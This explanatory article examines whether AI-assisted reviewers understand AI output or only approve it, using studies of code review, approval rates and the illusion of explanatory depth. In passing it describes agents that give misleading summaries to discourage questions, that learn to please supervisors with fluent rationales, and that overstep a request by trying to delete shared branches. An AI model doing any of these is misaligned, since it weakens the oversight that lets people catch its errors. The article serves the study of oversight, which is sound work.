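# How to tell whether people who review AI work with AI help understand it or only approve it

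## How does approving an AI's work differ from understanding it?

AI systems now write software, run experiments and draft documents, and many organisations ask a person to sign off the result before it is used. That person often has AI help too, such as a summary of the work, a list of possible faults or a recommendation to accept. An assisted reviewer is someone who judges AI output with this kind of help. Organisations can easily count what assisted reviewers approve, but finding out how much of it they understand is much harder. Research on the problem is scattered across software engineering, psychology and philosophy.

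Suppose two people on a software team have edited the same file in incompatible ways, and an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own) has chosen between the versions. A developer on the team sees the proposed change, called a pull request, with an "approve" button and a one-line summary: "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." The summary comes from *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents. Lumbroso points out that two agents could produce this same sentence, one as a true account of its choice and the other as a gloss that discourages further questions. The developer can open the file and compare the versions, or approve the change without checking.

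Approval is a reviewer's recorded decision to let an output or action go ahead, however much thought went into it. Throughput is the amount of work that passes through review in a given time, such as the number of pull requests a team merges in a week. A developer can approve a pull request, and so add to throughput, without opening the file.

### What an approval leaves open

A recorded approval does not show whether the decision was right or whether the reviewer understood the change. If 95% of the agent's changes are sound, a developer who approves all of them unread will be right 95% of the time, which may match a careful colleague's accuracy. Another developer can read every line, understand exactly what the newer version does, and still approve a mistake because nobody told the team that a customer's program relies on the older version. Lumbroso notes that even a one-word approval can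 follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

He defines a rubber stamp as approval the reviewer would have given regardless of the content. A single approval cannot show whether it was a rubber stamp, because that depends on what the reviewer would have done with a different change. Somebody has to vary the material and see whether the reviewer's decision changes.

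Lumbroso finds a similar gap outside software, in Stevenson and Doleac's study of felony sentencing in Virginia. When a defendant had a low risk score, the judge saw a ticked box recommending alternative punishment. Under the state's guidelines, judges were compliant whether they followed the recommendation or ignored it, and they didn't have to give a reason either way. Officials counted compliance every year. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score, a pattern that no single case file would have revealed. Lumbroso concedes that requiring written reasons might not have narrowed the difference, since people can write reasons to justify a decision they have already made.

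In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, 47 respondents (29.7% of those who explained why AI-written pull requests are harder to approve) cited unclear intent and doubts about whether the person submitting the code understood it. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard" and that senior staff wave through code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs. These impressions cannot establish how often reviewers approve code without reading it, but they do suggest why it might happen. A reviewer can ask a human author what a change was for, but often has to reconstruct the purpose of an agent's code. That work is tiring, and a fluent summary makes it easy to skip.

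### The change and the system that wrote it

In day-to-day review, a reviewer can easily understand a piece of work without understanding the system that produced it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguishes understanding a model's decision from understanding the model behind it, and treats them as different levels of one kind of understanding.

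The developer who compares both versions of the file knows what this change does, but she may not know what the agent will do next week, when the older version is the right one. The agent may have kept the newer version because the older one still called an endpoint (an address where a program answers requests) that the team had removed, or it may keep the newer version every time. The resulting code is identical either way, so reading it more closely will not help her find out which explanation is right. A colleague who has supervised the agent for months may predict its habits well without knowing anything about today's change.

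Rules and proposals differ on whether overseers should understand the AI system or the work it produces. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, though *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that the law is vague about how much they must understand. The paper proposes an examination focused on the work, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to an independent auditor. They would need a thorough grasp of the research's design and code, but would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry already knows. A reviewer could meet either standard without meeting the other. Understanding a change may be enough to decide whether to merge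 it, but deciding whether to let the agent merge its own changes from now on requires understanding the agent.

How deep the understanding must go also depends on the stakes. One practitioner in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) thought that a developer might not need to understand a short-lived prototype line by line, but must understand precisely every statement in a database migration. Another proposed aiming for "operational explainability", where engineers keep logs, diagrams and other tools so that they can diagnose the system and reconstruct how it works when they need to. This is reasonable, since few people on a large project ever knew all the code. But somebody must be able to reconstruct how the system works when it fails, and an organisation that relies on this would want to know beforehand who can.

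### Understanding as an ability

For the purpose of testing, reviewers understand a piece of work or a system if they can predict its behaviour, explain it, find its faults and judge how well they grasp it. A tester can check prediction by asking what the system will do with an input whose result the reviewer has not seen. To check explanation, the tester asks the reviewer to explain the work without AI help. The tester can also plant a known error in the material and see whether the reviewer finds it. To check how well reviewers judge their own grasp, the tester asks how sure they are of each judgement and compares the answers with how often the judgements prove right.

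This definition has a basis in philosophy. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) follows Wittgenstein in holding that understanding is an ability, not an experience. A person who understands something knows what depends on what, and so can correctly infer what would have happened if one thing had been different, or what will happen if someone changes a part. People show that they understand something by controlling, predicting or explaining it, and the more varied the questions they can answer, the deeper their understanding. The feeling of having understood is a fallible sign of this ability. Psychologists have found that people overrate how well they can explain how things work, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

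*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) applies the idea to technical artefacts, using "what if" questions about changes to the circumstances and the design. Such questions are easy to write for the merge conflict. What would have failed if the agent had kept the older version? What happens to an outdated phone app that still calls the removed endpoint? If the team restores the endpoint next month, is the newer version still the right choice? A developer who has simply trusted the summary will struggle to answer all of these.

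Yet that developer may well know that the newer version was right. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true on another person's word from understanding it. In the debate as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes it, a traveller can learn from a stranger that the next train arrives at 4:15 and so know it, but a teacher who explains diabetes has no guarantee that her students will grasp what she grasps. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of someone who accepts on testimony that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but who has only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. This person lacks what Hills calls cognitive control, which includes the ability to draw further inferences from the connection. Similarly, an AI summary can give its reader the correct verdict and even the correct reason, and the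 reader may still be unable to work out what follows when a detail changes.

Other philosophers think this contrast is exaggerated. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue that ordinary knowledge also involves abilities, so understanding needs no special ones. Stephen Grimm and Kenneth Boyd hold that understanding can pass from one person to another if the listener has the right background. For example, a colleague who hears that traffic made you late understands why you were late. In code review, likewise, an experienced engineer who reads that the older version "still referenced the removed endpoint" may understand the choice at once, while a novice learns only that there was a reason. Some people who relied on a summary will therefore have understood the work, and "what if" questions are a way to find out which.

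A reviewer who does well on one test of understanding may do poorly on another. Ylikoski warns against equating understanding with prediction, because people can anticipate how something behaves without being able to put what they know into words. A reviewer with long experience of an agent might predict its behavior accurately but explain it badly. Another might repeat the agent's explanation fluently but miss an error in the code it describes.

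### Why the difference matters for AI development

Governments and researchers look to human approval as a safeguard on powerful AI. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, issued a consensus statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. Bodkin and colleagues reply that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is "meaningless". That is slightly too strong, because even approval without understanding identifies who is responsible and gives others time to object. But it does very little to catch errors, because if a reviewer's answer doesn't depend on the content, faulty changes pass at the same rate as sound ones.

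Reviewers are under pressure to approve work without understanding it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop attending to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced developers who trust an agent's plan to show what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their larger worry is that a company will treat approvals as evidence of success and train its systems on them. A tired reviewer who accepts any fluent rationale would then teach the system to produce fluent rationales. Mitchell and colleagues call this failure plausible and do not claim to have measured it, but their reasoning is hard to fault. Lumbroso makes a related point about agents that supervise other agents. An agent that learns what its supervisor accepts has learned about the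 supervisor, not the task, and each added layer of supervision can compound the error.

Human review may also limit how fast AI research can go. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as quickly as Anthropic's model Claude generates it. They add that code review has already become a bottleneck inside the company, where the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (They caution that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.)

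They explain the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 80% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20%. Making the writing ten times faster speeds up the project about 3.6 times, and even instant writing would speed it up only 5 times. If an AI assistant also cuts review time to a quarter of what it was, the overall speed-up rises to about 7.7, and the maximum rises to 20.

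The calculation gives the same result whether or not the reviewers understood anything. If the assistant helps them understand each change in a quarter of the time, the faster pace doesn't reduce oversight. But if it only helps them approve each change that quickly, most of the limit that human review seemed to place on AI research is gone, even though a person still approved every change. Anyone who relies on review to keep AI development at a pace people can follow needs to know which of these is happening.

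Automated review can improve decisions about code without any person understanding the code better. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge, and a retrospective analysis by the company found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human understanding still matters because the reviewer would have missed about two thirds of those bugs, it may share some blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and people have to step in when the automation fails. One Anthropic employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and then realising that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", though this may not be typical of the staff.

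Public figures do not show how often people approve AI work without understanding it. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, under the definition of "leads", the human supervises, corrects course and approves outputs, but is not required to understand them. Correcting course well may take considerable understanding, but the definition would also cover a person who merely noticed a failed run and told the agent to try again. Bodkin and colleagues find the same ambiguity in how often people intervene in an agent's work, which they consider the closest to a measure of comprehension among the statistics Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

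## What do approval rates and review counts show?

Software that asks for approval usually logs the answers, so organisations have plenty of figures on what reviewers do. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic then made an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced the change, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

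Anthropic infers from the 97% that many users approve prompts by reflex. The company was arguing for the automated check, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. It also concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a user who read each of those carefully would approve nearly all of them.

The contrast with plans shows that users do not accept everything Claude proposes, but it has more than one explanation. Users may reject a plan, which covers a whole task, just to add a step or because they prefer another approach. A permission prompt concerns a single command, which may follow from a plan the user has already accepted. Few rejections at that stage could mean that users thought the work through when they reviewed the plan, or that they stopped reading the prompts after seeing so many.

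The prompts also cover only some of what the agent does. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules so broad that nearly any command could run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. Users who get tired of the prompts and turn them off no longer affect the approval rate, however little they check.

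Recognizing which commands to reject can take knowledge. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its log of incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The command looked like a reasonable response to the request. To object, the user would have to notice that the command affected more than her own machine and know that colleagues might still need those branches.

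### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose 5 out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects all 5, along with 25 harmless ones that looked suspicious. A second reviewer rejects 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the second reviewer catches an average of 0.15 dangerous ones and has about an 86% chance of missing all five.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts rejected | Harmless prompts rejected | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
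|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% | 97.5% |
| Random | 0.15 of 5 on average | 29.85 of 995 on average | 97% | 96.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 100% | 99.5% |

Let π be the share of prompts that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous prompts that a reviewer rejects, and f the share of harmless prompts that the same reviewer rejects. The overall rejection rate is then

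r = πh + (1 − π)f

An organisation that knows only the rejection rate, r, cannot work out h, the share of dangerous prompts a reviewer catches. If r is 3% and the share of prompts that are dangerous, π, is 0.5%, a reviewer who catches every dangerous prompt must be rejecting about 2.5% of the harmless ones, and a reviewer who catches none must be rejecting about 3.0%, a difference of only about half a percentage point.

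An approval rate becomes informative when someone knows roughly how many items are bad. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only 30 prompts must have approved at least 20 dangerous ones. Without an independent estimate, a 97% approval rate could be far too high or exactly right.

The last row of the table shows why a high approval rate can be reasonable. When nearly all the work is sound, a person who approves everything makes more correct decisions than the careful reviewer and causes no delays. The careful reviewer prevents five dangerous commands but makes 25 needless rejections, which is worthwhile only if one dangerous command does more harm than five needless rejections. A command that erases a company's customer database clearly does, but one that deletes a scratch file that takes a minute to recreate may not. As agents improve, approval rates should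 rise, and a manager who required a minimum number of rejections would be asking reviewers to reject good work.

We can distinguish a careful reviewer from one who answers at random only if we know which prompts were dangerous. So in one experiment, Anthropic swapped in a command it knew was dangerous, and most of its paid testers approved it.

### Reviews and comments

Code review leaves a fuller record than a permission prompt, because reviewers can write comments as well as approve. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose auditing what AI developers understand, checked this record for signs that people are paying less attention. They collected pull requests from 2,135 public repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from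 October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter's data included between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

A pull request counted as reviewed if at least one person other than its author filed a formal review within eight weeks. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the review rate stayed at about 80% throughout. The rate was typically lower for those with detected AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

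The comment rate changed much more. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level where the researchers detected no AI use, and to 36% where they did. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers were paying less attention.

Much of the fall comes from larger pull requests. The monthly totals in the paper imply that the average reviewed pull request in early 2024 had about 370 changed lines and 1.45 comments. In June 2026, the average was about 600 lines and 1.10 comments for pull requests with no sign of AI, and about 770 lines and 1.11 comments for those with signs of AI. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per pull request, even though each contained far more code. They may have been overloaded, but the extra lines may also have needed less discussion, especially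 since the count included automatically generated files.

Bodkin and colleagues recognised AI use from traces such as the signatures that coding tools leave in a project's history, and found them in 17% of pull requests by the end. Some tools leave no trace, so they acknowledge that the true share is higher and that the "no AI detected" group contains AI-written code. The gap in review rates disappears when they weight repositories by number of contributors instead of volume of pull requests. They also warn against treating stable figures as evidence of good comprehension or changing figures as proof of bad comprehension.

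The steady 80% also leaves out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed only about 20% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026. With the fleet accounts and the AI-marked work included, the share of merged pull requests reviewed by people fell from about 76% in early 2024 to about 68% in June 2026. Some of that drop may reflect a change in which repositories were active.

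Results vary across other samples of open-source work. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people produced with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, and concluded that reviewers engage with them more actively. A long pull request can attract more comments in total but fewer per line, so this finding is compatible with the falling rate per line. An organisation could therefore report rising or falling attention from the same records, depending on whether it counts comments per pull request or per line.

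Skipping a review can be a considered choice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. In those projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human work, the share stayed between 8% and 14%. The paper suggests that projects choose which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. That would be a sensible use of limited time if the perceived risk is close to the real risk.

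Review time is also hard to interpret. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, measured the time from the opening of a pull request to its first approval, but warns that this includes time the pull request's author spent finishing the work. A reviewer may also leave a pull request waiting overnight and then read it for two minutes. The researchers instead asked the startup's two engineers whether they read every changed line.

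Reading time and comment counts measure attention, not understanding, even when recorded perfectly. A request to rename a variable counts as one comment, and so does a warning that the code will delete customers' orders. A confused reviewer with a dozen questions may also leave more comments than one who understands the change completely and has nothing to add. Organisations can still use very low attention to decide where to test further, since nobody understands a change they haven't looked at.

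### When output doubles and reverts stay flat

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of review under pressure for throughput, though it covers only one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that it would use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

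This seems to have been a real increase in work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas developers gaming the target would probably have split their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features per developer also roughly doubled. He and colleagues are cautious about attributing the increase to AI, because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. Their main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, at 1.46 times.

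The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, but the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at about half. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month throughout, and handled the extra pull requests by approving more of them without comment.

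Yet the usual warning signs changed little. The company still merged most of its pull requests (85%, down from 91%), and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If lighter review had let through many faults that immediately broke the product, the company would probably have had to undo more changes. He and colleagues reasonably treat the nearly flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

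A steady revert rate is weak evidence that quality held steady. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault, and the team notices half of them and undoes half of those it notices. It will revert 1% of its changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but the team notices only a quarter of them, and still undoes half of those, it will still revert 1%. This could happen when people read less of the code, because they have fewer chances to notice faults.

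Some faults also take a long time to cause problems. A security hole may do no harm until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody can maintain may cause trouble only when somebody has to change it. He and colleagues found no excess of bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after AI-written pull requests, but two weeks is too short to catch such faults. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

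Even if the company's software was as sound as before, that doesn't show that its reviewers understood it. The AI may have written better code, or the AI reviewer may have caught problems that people used to catch.

### What reviewers do before they approve

Logs cannot show how a reviewer reached a decision, so researchers have to ask reviewers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents and identified four shortcuts in how they review finished work. The interviews can't show how common each shortcut is today, because they took place in July and August 2025 and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large company as the researchers.

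Many of these developers judged an agent's work by its plan. They worked hard to agree on a plan, then assumed that the agent had followed it. One said, "I just look at the plan," and added that he did not care what the agent did in between. If Claude Code's users work this way, that would help explain why they reject so many plans and so few commands. This is efficient if the agent keeps to the plan, but another developer complained that agents forget important technical decisions within hours and make different ones.

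Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One found it easier to look at test results than to go through the code, and another thought that people could stop reading the code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests. That condition is hard to meet because agents often write the tests too, and projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* merged agents' changes to tests without review more often than any other kind of agent work. These findings come from different developers, but a team that trusted passing tests and also merged test changes without review would be relying on tests that nobody had read.

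A third shortcut was to skim. Developers glanced at the function names and inputs in a change, or checked that the agent's summary matched its stated reasons. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to expose an error in the logic. An agent's summary may also repeat a mistake in its code.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when the work went beyond their own knowledge. One said he usually has to trust the model when it uses a software library he doesn't know. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

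These accounts are in tension with what reviewers say they value. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* placed more importance on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving a pull request. But these were self-reported standards, and the survey did not measure how they reviewed in practice. A developer can sincerely hold that standard and still rely on the test results when twenty pull requests are waiting.

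Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that reviewers need the shortcuts because the systems produce more than anyone can read. They have a point. People have always reviewed colleagues' work selectively, and a developer who knows where an agent tends to fail may learn more from a quick look at the right file than a newcomer would from reading everything. But each shortcut depends on an assumption about the agent or the tests, and the approval doesn't record whether the reviewer had good reason to make it.

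Reading every line doesn't show that a reviewer understands the code either. One developer in the study reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions in meetings that depend on his knowing exactly how the code works. Another had just shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. After admitting that he was no judge of Go, he said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

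## Why do people think they understand more than they do?

A developer who reads every line of a code change in an unfamiliar language and sees nothing wrong may believe he understands the change. Psychologists have studied beliefs like his for more than twenty years, mostly by asking people about household objects. Many people say they understand a zipper fairly well, but they get stuck when they try to write down how it works, and then they rate their understanding lower. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University reported this pattern, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, in 2002.

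### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes how the original experiments worked. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as can openers and zippers. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next, and rated their understanding of those four again.

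Participants then answered a question that they could get right only if they knew the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated the procedure and asked, for example, how pulling the handle of a hand-operated air pump causes air to enter the chamber. Participants answered and rated their understanding a third time. They then read an expert's explanation and rated how well they had understood the device before reading it and how well they understood it now. These last two ratings show whether a person who has just learned how a pump works admits that she didn't know before.

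In the original experiments, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had at the start. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that people explaining a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct parts, and often don't notice the gaps until they start explaining. The first participants were Yale students, but Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern in a less educated group. When they warned people in advance that a test was coming, ratings still fell, but by less, according to *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a Skeptophilia blog post that quotes the paper.

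General overconfidence cannot explain the results, because the illusion depends on the kind of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about facts (such as national capitals), stories (the plots of films) and procedures (such as how to cook pasta). According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, people did not overestimate their knowledge of procedures, and overestimated their knowledge of facts and stories much less than that of devices. One likely reason is that people can easily check this sort of knowledge. Somebody who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan finds out as soon as she tries to name it, but somebody with a vague idea of how a lock works may never think it through far enough to notice what she is missing. If code review follows the same pattern, a reviewer may correctly judge whether she knows which files a change touches and how to run the program, but be wrong about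 whether she understands why it works.

Later researchers found the illusion in people other than university students. Mills and Keil (2004) found a clear illusion about devices among second and fourth graders. Others have found that adults overestimate how well they understand political policies, economic issues and mental disorders. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites studies that found the illusion in experts as well as novices, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent it.

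### What people mistake for an explanation

Suppose an AI agent has changed an online shop's software so that it retries failed payments. The reviewer knows what "retry" means and can see the function that does it. But sometimes a bank takes the money and its confirmation gets lost. The software then tries again, and the customer may pay twice unless both requests carry the same identifier, which lets the bank recognise the repeat. A reviewer can know the name of every part of this code and never think of this problem. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes why Rozenblit and Keil suspected that this happens often: people who can name the main parts of a system tend to assume that they understand how the whole thing works, even if they know little about what goes on inside each part.

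Being able to see the parts can also make people think they understand more than they do. Someone holding a zipper can work out much of how it works by moving the slider and watching the teeth, and she may think she is remembering it. Similarly, a reviewer with the code on her screen can follow a payment from one function to the next and feel that she knows the route. That may be enough if she can reopen the code when something fails. But she has this feeling before she has tried to trace a difficult case, so she can't use it to judge whether she would succeed.

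People find it hard to tell when they have explained enough, because each part of a system has parts of its own. Most people rarely have to explain how things work, so they rarely find out that they can't. Reviewers are in the same position if their job only requires them to approve or reject work.

Some of the overestimation may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" The person wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves work. People who say they understand a speaker may mean that they know what it does and how to use it, which is often true.

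Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea on 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of a list of devices, as in the original experiments, while others rated how well they understood each device's physical and mechanical workings. All of them then explained a zipper and an air pump. Ratings fell much less among the students who had thought about the workings from the start, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. For the air pump, they say the illusion disappeared. They conclude that much of the original effect came from people answering one question at the start and a different one at the end.

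This is a serious criticism, although it rests on only two objects. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz used the original training, which showed participants what a deep explanation of a mechanism looks like, so the training evidently didn't stop people from rating something else. Their second prediction also failed. They thought that people knew more than their explanations revealed, and that comparing a device with similar ones would help them express it, but the explanations stayed shallow and the fall in ratings grew. So people may have misread the first question, but they still couldn't explain the devices well.

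The criticism gives organisations another reason to distrust a reviewer's bare statement that she understands a change. She may mean that she knows what the change is for, while her manager takes her to mean that she knows how it could go wrong. Neither will notice the misunderstanding unless someone asks a more specific question.

### Knowledge that belongs to someone else

People also seem to mistake access to knowledge for their own knowledge. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had just searched the internet for explanations thought themselves better able to explain unrelated things they had not looked up. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes a related experiment in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented phenomena. Participants could not have known how these worked, but they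 rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to get.

Rabb, Fernbach and Sloman (2019) argue that people routinely fail to separate what they know from what others in their community know. Almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few people can say why. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that these illusions will grow as outside sources become easier to consult, and an assistant that explains any line of code on request is very easy for a reviewer to consult. The prediction is plausible but far from settled. In other experiments, people who had just used ChatGPT to find answers felt less able to explain unrelated topics than people who had used no outside help.

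Relying on other people's knowledge isn't a fault in itself. Keil points out that most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become results, and that science works because they know which specialists to trust. Knowing whom to ask is part of a reviewer's competence too, but it only helps if somebody has the knowledge. A reviewer can defer to a person who wrote the payment code, but if an agent wrote it and everyone on the team assumes that a colleague has checked it, each of them may feel that the team understands the code even though none of them does.

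### Tests with AI systems

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who had read explanations of an AI model's decisions. They observed 40 participants directly and ran a second study online with 107 crowd workers, none of whom needed technical knowledge. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading in a spreadsheet showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate.

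The shading came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a single prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose the model gives borrowers an average risk of 30% and gives one borrower 50%. SHAP splits the 20-point difference among the facts about her. It might attribute 15 points to a bad credit record and 8 to living in a rural area, and subtract 3 because she has a degree. This accounts for her score exactly, but it doesn't show how the model would score someone else. A bad credit record might add 15 points for her and only 2 for a borrower in a city, because the model can weigh one fact differently depending on the others.

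The model in the study used seven facts about each borrower. Five had two possible values, one had three and one had four, which makes 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 combinations. Sixteen loan requests could cover at most about 4% of them. Participants could look for patterns in the requests they saw, but they had to guess how the model would treat other borrowers.

The participants then completed several tasks, including writing a detailed explanation of how the model made its predictions. Most rated their understanding lower afterwards. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people without technical training are prone to overestimating their understanding when they rely on explanations of single decisions. Professionals may not be much less prone to this. The paper cites research by Kaur and colleagues, who found that even data scientists and machine learning engineers took visual explanations of models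 at face value and failed to use them to uncover problems.

Like those explanations, an agent's summary of a code change gives a reason for one decision. A reviewer who has read dozens of sensible summaries may come to feel she knows how the agent makes decisions in general, even though she has seen only the cases that happened to come up. Unlike SHAP, a written summary also doesn't guarantee that its reasons account for what the agent did.

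A recent preprint, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, tested whether the way people receive an explanation affects how well they think they understand it. The experiment divided 102 university students into three groups. The first put four questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had fixed in advance. The second received the same texts directly, and the third received nothing. All the students predicted how well they could explain the answers, then wrote their explanations and rated them.

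The chatbot group had the largest gap between prediction and later self-rating, and wrote less accurate explanations than the students who received the same texts without a chatbot. Both groups had the same information, so the content of the answers can't explain the difference. Perhaps the students with the chatbot read less carefully after asking for an answer, or trusted that they could get it again. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also needs repeating, because each group had about 34 students, assuming the groups were equal in size. Some of the evidence about quality came from measures such as length and variety of vocabulary, which are poor guides to correctness, but human coders also judged the quality of the explanations.

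For review, the useful comparison is between the two groups who received information, because their summaries were identical. Organisations often ask whether an AI summary is accurate, but if the result holds up, reviewers could receive perfectly accurate information and still overestimate what they know.

Making people aware of the illusion may not change what they do. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 students outside computer science to rate how well they understood ChatGPT, and the average was 4.17 out of 7. Eighty students then explained how ChatGPT produces its answers, and their ratings fell. The other 90 read a university's warning about the risks of using AI-generated text, and their ratings rose. The warning mentioned unreliable and invented sources, so the students may have learned something from it, but it did not describe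 how the system works. An organisation that gives its reviewers a page about the limits of AI could likewise leave them thinking they understand the system better than they do.

Neither exercise changed how likely the students said they were to submit ChatGPT's text as their own, or how acceptable they thought this was. These questions were about cheating, so the answers don't show whether a reviewer who discovers a gap in her understanding will check the next change more carefully. Research on politics also gives mixed results. Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that people who tried to explain how a policy works became less extreme in their views about it. Sloman and Vives found in 2022 that this happened only for policies that people judged by their consequences. Explaining the policy made little difference when people saw a sacred value at stake.

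### What a lower rating can show

The usual account of the illusion, that explaining something makes people notice the gaps in what they know about it, seems incomplete. It predicts that explaining a zipper should lower people's ratings of how well they understand zippers and leave their other ratings alone. In 2023, Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain one thing and then rate their understanding of six, including five they had not explained. Ratings fell for those five as well, even when they came from an unrelated domain. In two of the experiments, a control group copied out an explanation instead of writing their own, and their ratings also fell, though by less.

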